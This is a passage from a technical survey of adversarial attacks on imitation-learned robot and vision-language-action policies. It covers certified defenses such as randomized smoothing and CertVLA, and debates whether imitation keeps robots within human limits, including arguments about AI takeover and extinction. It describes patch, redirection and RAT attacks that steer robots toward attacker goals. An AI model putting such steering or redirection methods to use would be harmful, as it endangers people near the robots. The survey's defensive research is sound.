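Such a policy could hardly perform its task, because its actions would barely change when an object moves. Suppose a cube covering 10 by 10 pixels moves to another part of the table. About 200 pixels change, and if each of their 600 color values changes by half the brightness scale, the Euclidean distance between the two images is $0.5\sqrt{600} \approx 12.2$. With a constant of 0.0055, the policy's actions for the two positions could differ by only 0.07. The faint attack changes the image by nearly as much in Euclidean distance, so a single constant cannot rule out a large response to the attack while still allowing one to the cube's movement.

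Wu and colleagues measure the largest change to any single value, which better separates the cube from an attack because the cube changes some values by 0.5, eight times the attacker's limit. But with this measure, each layer's norm depends on a sum of absolute weights. A unit that reads a whole image has thousands of weights, so the product of the layer norms can become very large.

Some work computes such bounds for image-based policies. *STEP* (2026) finds that the network in a diffusion policy has a finite Lipschitz bound, and that gradient-based estimates are much tighter. However, those estimates don't prove a bound, because the gradients are measured at sampled inputs and the policy may be more sensitive at others. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) computes a region containing every action chunk the policy could output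 for features within a box around the normal image's features. Its guarantee for a moved camera is statistical and covers randomly sampled camera positions, not the worst position an attacker could choose.

#### From one action to the total reward

Wu and colleagues also bound the loss of reward over a whole rollout. Let $\gamma$ be the discount that makes later rewards count less, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward per step, and $\epsilon$ the attacker's budget. The expected loss is at most

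$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(L_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}L_P\Big)\, L\,\epsilon$$

where $L_r$ and $L_P$ limit how much a small change in state or action can alter the reward and the probabilities of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all three other constants equal to 1, and $L\epsilon = 0.15$, the bound is 1,500. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

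The assumption about $L_P$ is a more basic problem. In deterministic physics, each action leads to a single next state, and two slightly different actions generally lead to different ones. The theorem's measure of distance between probabilities is then 1, its maximum, however similar the actions are, so no finite $L_P$ exists. The simulated walkers have deterministic physics, so the rollout guarantee doesn't apply to them.

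### Averaging over noisy copies of the image

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the observation, runs the policy on each and averages the actions:

$$\tilde\pi(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(o+e)\big], \qquad e \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noisy copies of a clean image and of a slightly perturbed one largely overlap, so the policy's average outputs over the two sets cannot differ much. The certificate treats the policy as a black box, which makes it practical for large networks.

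Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive a certificate for a continuous output such as a steering angle. If $C$ is the variance of the output across the noisy copies, a perturbation of Euclidean size $R$ shifts the average by at most $\sqrt{C}\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1}$. Setting this equal to the tolerance $\eta$ gives the largest perturbation the certificate covers:

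$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\Big(1+\frac{\eta^2}{C}\Big)}$$

If $\sigma = 0.1$, the tolerance is 0.1, and the action's standard deviation across the noisy copies is 0.02, then $R$ is about 0.18. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 84-by-84 image, changes each pixel value by a third of one brightness step out of 255. Covering the attack of size 9.1 with the same ratio of tolerance to variance would require $\sigma \approx 5$, which is five times the full brightness range.

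Zhang and Frank tighten the certificate by also measuring the gradient of the smoothed output. In this example, $R$ rises to 0.5 in the best possible case, when the action responds exactly linearly to the noise. They tested the method on predicting the rotation of handwritten digits, which is much simpler than controlling a robot.

#### Two good ways around an obstacle

Averaging actions brings back a problem of direct regression, even in policies designed to avoid it. If the policy steers left (-1) around an obstacle on half of the noisy copies of an observation and right (+1) on the other half, the average is 0, and the policy steers straight into the obstacle. The variance of the actions is 1, so even the certificate for a tolerance of 0.1 shrinks to $R \approx 0.01$.

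One alternative is to take the median. According to *Detection as Regression* (2020), a median is always an output the original model could produce, and extreme values distort it less than they distort a mean. The median would be either left or right, but when the copies are evenly split, a tiny perturbation can switch it. If an action has several components, taking the median of each may also produce a combination that no single copy produced. *Center Smoothing* (2021) avoids this by choosing one complete output that is close to most of the others, and it gives no answer when it cannot find a reliable center.

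Smoothed outputs are easier to certify when they come from a short list. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's responses into categories, such as robot commands, and certifies the category. This method works better for a command like "stop" than for the exact path of a gripper.

#### The test on cloned policies

In the earlier version of their study, Kalra and colleagues averaged each policy's actions over 100 noisy copies of the image. On Lift, this smoothing raised the diffusion policy's success rate under attack from 0.25 to 0.98. On Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block, the policy's score rose only from 0.23 to 0.24.

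Averaging incompatible actions is a plausible reason for the failure on Push-T, since the pusher can often approach the block from more than one side. But Kalra and colleagues chose the noise levels to preserve performance on clean images, which suggests that averaging alone did not ruin the policy. The noise was also weaker on Push-T. Its standard deviation was 0.05, less than the 0.0625 by which the attack could shift each pixel, while the standard deviation on Lift was 0.1.

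Kalra and colleagues measured the 0.98 in tests and computed no certified radius. The calculation above suggests that any such radius would be far smaller than the perturbation in their attack. An attacker could also optimize the perturbation over many noisy copies, so that it works on the average. With 100 copies and 100 denoising steps, the defense requires 10,000 network evaluations per decision, although many of them can run in parallel.

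### Using noise to certify a whole rollout

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly. Their policy adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on the result, without averaging anything, so it can still go left or right around an obstacle. If the rollout succeeds with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack it succeeds with probability at least

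$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is the combined Euclidean size of all the perturbations in the rollout. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the physics. It covers compounding errors and an attacker who watches the rollout and saves the budget for critical moments.

The guarantee is weak because one budget has to cover the whole task. With $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the guaranteed success rate is 74 percent for a total budget of 0.1 and 9 percent for a budget of 0.3. Shifting every value in a single image by 16/256 requires a budget of 9.1.

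Kumar and colleagues tested agents trained by reinforcement learning on CartPole, a simple car-control task and two Atari games with 84-by-84 grayscale images. On CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the certified reward was higher than the reward undefended agents obtained under an actual attack. The certificates did not extend to a full game of Pong. The theorem doesn't depend on how a policy was trained, so it would also apply to a behavior-cloned policy that tolerates the noise.

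Many policies may not tolerate smoothing. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing at $\sigma = 0.1$ reduced the success rate without an attack to about 65 percent. The researchers therefore recommend running the policies without smoothing, but then the certificate doesn't cover the policy in use.

### CertVLA

Patches need another kind of certificate because they can change a few pixels by any amount. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, August 2026) certifies VLA models against them. It builds on *PatchCleanser* (2021), which protects image classifiers by masking parts of the image and checking whether the label changes. Some of the CertVLA team also made the UPA-RFAS patch.

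The attacker may put anything inside one connected region of the image, as long as the region fits in a square $P$ pixels wide. The region may move between decisions. The defender doesn't know where it is, so the method uses a grid of $K$ overlapping masks, at least one of which must cover it completely. For masks $M$ pixels wide and spaced $s$ pixels apart, this requires

$$P \le M - s + 1$$

Masks 75 pixels wide can therefore guarantee coverage of a 38-pixel patch if they are no more than 38 pixels apart.

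#### Checking one decision

Robot actions vary slightly whenever a mask hides part of the scene, so exact agreement would be too strict. CertVLA looks for approximate agreement:

1. Cover the image with mask $i$ and compute an action chunk $A_i$, called the anchor.
2. Keep that mask in place, add each possible second mask $j$ in turn, and compute the chunks $A_{ij}$.
3. Measure the average difference $d(A_{ij}, A_i)$ over the actions the robot would execute. The scale is the one used for normalized action discrepancy, where 1 is the largest error the controls allow.
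4. Divide the difference by $Q_{ij}$, the 95th percentile of the differences that the same pair of masks causes in unattacked rollouts. Accept the anchor if

$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}} \le \tau$$

5. If the anchor fails, try the next first mask. If every anchor fails, execute the one with the smallest recorded disagreement and mark the decision as uncertified.

The proof relies on some second mask $j^*$ covering the whole patch. Once both masks are applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the attacker could not influence the action chunk $A_{ij^*}$. The accepted anchor agreed with every second-mask prediction, including $A_{ij^*}$. The robot's action is therefore within $\tau Q_{ij^*}$ of a prediction made without the patch, even if the patch was visible when the policy computed the anchor.

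The size of the tolerance matters because $d$ is an average. If the robot executes eight actions with seven components each, an average difference of 0.04 allows a total difference of $56 \times 0.04 = 2.24$. Two of the 56 values could differ by the most the controls allow if the others match exactly, so the robot could open its gripper at the wrong moment and still be within the tolerance.

Lu and colleagues choose $\tau$ using a separate group of unattacked rollouts. For each rollout, they find the smallest threshold that would certify every decision, then set $\tau$ to roughly the median of these thresholds. A new unattacked rollout therefore has at least a 50 percent chance of having every decision certified, assuming it resembles the calibration rollouts. A higher threshold would certify more rollouts but allow larger deviations.

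#### Combining the checks over a rollout

CertVLA certifies a rollout only if every decision passes. The theorem then guarantees that each action chunk the robot executed was close to one the policy would have produced in the same state with the patch hidden. It doesn't guarantee that the robot followed its normal path, because small permitted deviations can add up.

CertVLA also doesn't guarantee task success by itself. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues assume that every rollout whose actions stay within the tolerances completes the task, a condition they call dual-mask rollout correctness. This assumption is strong because it covers every allowed combination of deviations and requires the policy to work with parts of the scene hidden. Trials with random masks can support it but cannot prove it. CertVLA certifies the actions of a whole rollout, while Kumar and colleagues certify the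 probability of success.

The table shows success rates under attack, averaged over the four usual groups of simulated tasks. A certified success is a rollout that completed the task and passed every check.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
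| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The averages hide some weak results. Against textured objects, OpenVLA-OFT had a certified success rate of only 37 percent on the Long tasks.

Lu and colleagues' certified rates measure how many rollouts passed under particular attacks. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified accuracy in image classification as the share of images on which no allowed patch can change the correct answer, so it is a lower bound for every allowed attack. A different patch could make more of Lu and colleagues' checks fail and so lower their certified rate. Their proof only ensures that such a patch cannot make a bad action pass as a certified one.

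#### Cost and limits

With $K$ masks, one decision requires up to $K + K^2$ masked predictions. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 masks, which gives 4,160 predictions in the worst case and 65 if the first anchor passes. If the policy took a tenth of a second per prediction and ran them one after another, a decision would take between 6.5 seconds and about seven minutes. Rejecting an anchor at its first failed check and running predictions in parallel both save time.

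Larger masks lowered both success and certified success because they hid more of the scene. Smaller masks require a denser grid or a smaller limit on patch size. In the tests that varied the number of masks, the limit was 38 pixels on a side. A patch that size covers 2.9 percent of the 224-pixel-wide images that OpenVLA uses, compared with 5 percent for the patches in several of the attacks described earlier.

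CertVLA cannot check whether the attacker has respected the limit. It may still report a certificate when the proof no longer applies, for example when a textured object fills the wrist camera's view as the gripper closes, or when someone places two patches far apart. The guarantee also does not cover faint noise over the whole image, a colored spotlight or false joint readings.

Lu and colleagues tested CertVLA on a real Piper arm controlled by π0.5, with ten trials of a pick-and-place task per condition. The arm succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch and no defense, and six times with both. Three of those six successes were certified. The difference between four and six successes in ten could easily be chance, so the evidence that CertVLA helps in practice comes mainly from simulation.

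## Does imitation keep a robot's behavior within human limits?

A common argument for the safety of imitation is that a machine copying a person will act only as a person might. For a robot, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training adjusts the policy to match recorded human actions.
2. On the demonstrations, the match is close.
3. Therefore, whatever the robot does in use is something a person might do in the same scene.

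Many of the attacked policies had learned from people and completed over 90 percent of their tasks on clean images. They still froze, swerved or closed the gripper on nothing when an attacker changed the image. The argument fails because a close match on the demonstrations is an average, while its conclusion covers every observation. If $D$ is the distribution of demonstrated observations and $a_H(o)$ is the demonstrator's action, then

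$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\,\|\pi_\theta(o)-a_H(o)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{does not imply} \quad \pi_\theta(o)\in\mathcal{H}(s(o)) \text{ for every } o$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the human behavioral range. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.01 allows the largest possible error on one demonstrated image in a hundred, and any error at all on images outside the demonstrations.

If only one image in a billion makes a driving policy swerve, a camera taking ten images a second would capture one about every three years of continuous driving, so ordinary testing would probably miss it. But an attacker who finds a pattern with the same effect can show it in every frame.

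### Christiano's copycat

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues against building a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano objects that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine usually cannot match a person exactly, and its behavior depends on how it approximates that person.

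His example is a person who stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95 percent of attempts and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot can stack them only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can fail just as the person does. One standard measure of the difference between the robot's behavior $r$ and the person's behavior $h$ is

$$\sum_x r(x)\ln\frac{r(x)}{h(x)}$$

This measure is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, because the person never does that. It is only $\ln(1/0.05) \approx 3$ if the robot fails by knocking the pile over every time, so that is the best imitation by this standard. Stacking slowly is the useful behavior even though it lies outside the human range, so leaving that range is not always bad.

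Teaching a robot by operating its arm remotely avoids part of this problem, because the arm can physically repeat every recorded motion. But the person and the network still process the camera image differently, and adversarial perturbations exploit that difference.

### The argument about extinction

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue only that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. They say that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A machine that gained control and accepted extinction would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person, whereas an advanced imitator would probably imitate people well.

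Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections. Most involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own goals, and none involves an attacker who alters the input. One objection, from Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), is that a system that imitates human decisions well may have to reproduce the planning behind them, and so become a planner itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human plans from optimal ones. Because this dispute is about what an imitator might do on ordinary inputs, attacks on robot arms provide little evidence either way.

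The attacks bear on the assumption that an advanced imitator imitates well. Whether a judge could tell a policy from a person depends on who chooses the images. A cloned driver might pass as human for hours on ordinary roads, but a judge who could add a computed pattern to the image might recognize it as a machine in seconds. Cohen and Hutter could answer that an advanced imitator would respond to the pattern as a person would. That may be true, but then an imitator must be robust to such patterns to count as "advanced", and close imitation of ordinary driving doesn't establish that robustness.

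### A guarantee for a different kind of imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove something close to the human-limits claim. Their learner keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted the demonstrator's choices. At each step, it does the following:

1. Select the candidates with enough weight to take seriously. A setting $\alpha$ controls how many this includes.
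2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any selected candidate gives it.
3. Choose among the actions with those probabilities, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

If one candidate assigns probability 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, and another assigns 0.7 and 0.3, the learner goes left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. If one assigns probability 1 to left and the other assigns probability 1 to right, the learner always asks.

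As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those selected, the learner never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Including the times it asks, with probability $q$, the total probability of an action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\min_{\pi'} \pi'(a\mid h) + q\,P_H(a\mid h) \;\le\; (1+q)\,P_H(a\mid h)$$

If the demonstrator would take an action one time in a million, the learner therefore takes it at most two times in a million at that step. This increase can compound over a long task, but Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner.

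The numerical bound is very weak. With two possible actions, 100 steps, an initial weight of 0.1 on the true model and $\alpha = 0.01$, the true model stays among those selected with a probability of at least 90 percent. But the bound on an event is informative only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is below one divided by a number with thousands of digits. The bound also grows with the number of possible actions, and a robot arm with seven controls and 256 settings for each has about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible actions.

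In a toy example, the learner did far better than the bound. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate models. It asked for help in an average of about 487 of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

Observation attacks don't contradict the theorem. It allows almost any environment, including one where someone tampers with the camera, and compares the learner with a demonstrator who receives the same altered images. Cloned policies fall outside it because they don't meet its conditions:

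- **A correct candidate.** One of the models must match the demonstrator's behavior exactly. For a robot with a camera, this includes the person's response to every adversarial image. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often infeasible.
- **A demonstrator on call.** The learner asks less and less often, but it must always be able to ask. A cloned policy outputs an action for every image, however strange.
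- **A suitable $\alpha$.** It has to be well below the initial weight of the true model, which the designers don't know.
- **A fair environment.** The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. An attacker who waits until the person has stopped choosing the actions breaks this condition.

Engineers could approximate the learner by training several networks and calling a person when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 method by Menda and others that defers to the demonstrator in this way, and its designers found it more robust. But an attack could transfer between networks trained on the same demonstrations, because they may share a weakness. One pattern could then push them all toward the same wrong action, and the system would not call a person because the networks would still agree.

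### What the replies leave standing

These failures need an attacker, so the risk depends partly on where the robot works. A robot in a locked factory, for example, may never encounter an adversarial patch. The attacker often needs the policy's weights, but not always, because patterns that Kalra and colleagues computed for one type of policy often worked on others.

An attacker may not need access to a robot policy. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports patches computed entirely on Prismatic-7B, a vision-language model that developers used to build robot policies. The patches lowered the success of two such policies, OpenVLA and UniVLA, well below what it was with a random or blank patch. On long tasks, however, they added relatively little to the effect of a random patch.

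Policies can depart from human behavior even without an attacker. The diffusion policy trained on 30 demonstrations reached for a cup when shown a picture of a cat, and randomly chosen spotlights caused most of SmolVLA's failures in simulation. Imitation therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot's behavior stays within human limits, though that may still be a good prediction for a policy working in conditions close to its demonstrations.

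Most of the evidence suggests that attacks make robots clumsy and don't give them new skills, but some attacks produce competent behavior with the wrong aim. For example, lines that Boloor and colleagues painted at simulated intersections sometimes sent a car in the wrong direction without causing a collision or traffic violation.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, try to make a robot carry out a whole task of the attacker's choice. Earlier attacks of this kind matched the policy's actions to fixed targets, which become unsuitable once the robot moves somewhere unexpected. Ye and colleagues run the attack, see which states the robot reaches, and compute new targets for those states before updating the perturbation. This improved redirection across several VLA models and simulators.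 If the model can already perform the attacker's task, the attack adds no new skill, but it can still make the robot use its existing skills to cause harm.

The robot's body also limits what an attack can do, because altering the camera image can't make an arm exert more force than its motors can produce. That limit applies however the policy was trained, so it doesn't come from imitation. A designer could also let the policy output only short motions that people have recorded, but the policy might still choose and order them in ways a person wouldn't. With 4,096 motions, there are about $10^{36}$ possible sequences of ten, and no dataset shows people performing more than a tiny fraction of them.

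The most promising argument that imitation can keep a robot's behavior within human limits under attack relies on better defenses. If a policy's clean action is at least $\eta$ inside the human range, and a certificate guarantees that no allowed perturbation changes the action by more than $\eta$, the attacked action also stays in the range. So far, such certificates cover either tiny perturbations or patches under strong assumptions. Empirical defenses give only partial protection.

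A defense could also keep the robot's behavior within human limits by stopping the robot, since a person who distrusted the camera might also stop. The joint-sensor check by Wang and colleagues could trigger such a stop instead of hiding parts of the image. Stopping reliably may be easier than completing the task reliably, although stopping a car on a highway is not always safe.

### Human range and human ability

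Takeover is the hardest case for the claim that imitation keeps a robot's behavior within human limits, because the robot does something purposeful that it never learned. In tests by Yin and colleagues, operators steered robots to goals outside their training and made them trace the letters S, P, I and N.

The new ability came from the operator, who chose one of four patches or none at each decision. Each choice carried up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information, so 25 decisions carried up to about 58 bits, enough to pick one route out of $5^{25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$. The policy supplied the motor skill to turn each choice into a short movement but had no part in planning the route.

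Human limits can mean the human behavioral range, which is what a demonstrator might do in a particular scene, or human ability, which is everything a person could make the robot do with its controls. A robot that traces the letter S instead of delivering a package has left the behavioral range but is still within human ability, because anyone with a joystick could have made it trace the letter. The same is true of a car that swerves into the oncoming lane.

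The attacks described here are strong evidence that imitation doesn't keep a robot's behavior within the human range. They are almost no evidence that an imitator could outperform people, since none of them gave a robot a skill beyond human ability. Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction depends mostly on whether an imitator could outperform people, because taking control of humanity would require abilities that no person has shown. Everyday safety depends more on whether the robot's behavior stays within the human range, because hitting a pedestrian takes no special ability.

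An operator may not always be necessary. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, automated the steering of simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning. People first compare pairs of short behavior clips, and a "intention policy" learns from their choices to act as the attacker wants. A second network then learns to shift the victim's sensor readings, within a small limit, so that its actions resemble those of the intention policy:

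$$\min_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid \tilde s_\alpha)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{intent}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde s_\alpha$ is the altered reading, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the measure from the block-stacking example, and $h(s)$ gives more weight to the states that matter most for the attack. The target actions come from a policy that can perform the new task, so this attack avoids the problem that made the target-matching attack by Yin and colleagues fail. The planning still happens outside the victim, but a network does it instead of a person using a keyboard.

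### Is imitation the cause?

Policies that learn from rewards are vulnerable too, so imitation cannot be the only cause. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports successful attacks on agents trained to play four Atari games with three reinforcement learning methods, DQN, TRPO and A3C. The TRPO and A3C agents seemed more resistant than the DQN agents. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker controlled an opponent in simulated robot games and did not tamper with the victim's sensors. The opponents reliably won with seemingly random movements, after less than 3 percent as much training as their victims.

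The few direct comparisons give conflicting results on whether imitation makes a policy more or less vulnerable. In painted-line tests by Boloor and colleagues in the CARLA simulator, the attacks worked better against the driving policy trained with rewards than against the one trained by imitation, though some patterns caused both to commit violations.

But the reward-trained driver was worse to begin with. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced both drivers, reports that the reward-trained driver had 12 days of driving experience, compared with 14 hours of demonstrations for the imitator. Unlike the imitator, it trained without dropout or altered copies of the images. The imitator had also practiced recovering from shifted starting positions. The result may therefore reflect these differences rather than the choice between imitation and rewards.

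*Adversarial Attacks Against Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning policies were more robust than policies trained by imitation or by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains on it. *Spectral Robustness Analysis of Deep Imitation Learning* also reports that ordinary reinforcement learning was more robust than inverse reinforcement learning on Atari games. This second result is weak evidence about behavior cloning, because inverse reinforcement learning, unlike behavior cloning, trains on a reward.

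Which method looks safer can also depend on the type of attack. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares models trained by rewards with models trained by supervised learning, the method behind behavior cloning. The reward-trained models resisted a standard gradient attack much better. Under an attack that only queries the model, their robustness was 11.96 percent, compared with 11.6 percent for the supervised models. Reward training had mainly made the gradients less useful to the attacker. However, when both kinds of model also trained on adversarial examples, the reward-trained models did better even under the query attack, at 32.41 percent compared with 19.55 percent.

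Imitation could make attacks worse by limiting what a policy experiences. *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning* points out that imitators can struggle to recover from errors. A skilled demonstrator may record few mistakes, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error makes many during training and sees what follows.

Cloned policies may be fragile because they learn from a fixed dataset, and copying people may have little to do with it. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) provides some indirect support for this. It compares agents that learned from fixed recordings with agents that practiced in the simulator, using rewards in both cases. Under adversarial changes to their actions, the agents trained on recordings did slightly worse on a hopping task, and their average reward on a four-legged task fell below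 zero. The researchers attribute this to insufficient experience, and if they are right, the same explanation may apply to cloned policies. But the attacks changed the agents' actions, so the results may not carry over to altered images.

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same network, with the same pretrained image encoder, one from demonstrations and the other from rewards, until both succeeded equally often on clean images. A third copy could learn from demonstrations that include many recoveries, to separate the effect of experience from that of the training objective. Researchers would then recompute gradient and query attacks against each copy and record its actions as well as its success rate. None of the comparisons above controls for all of this, so the evidence doesn't show whether imitation raises or lowers vulnerability.

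The patches computed on Prismatic-7B suggest that the weakness in VLA models predates their training on robot tasks. Prismatic-7B had the weakness before it had ever controlled a robot, and kept it after developers trained it on demonstrations. Training it with rewards would probably preserve much of the weakness too, unless that training also changed how the model processes images.
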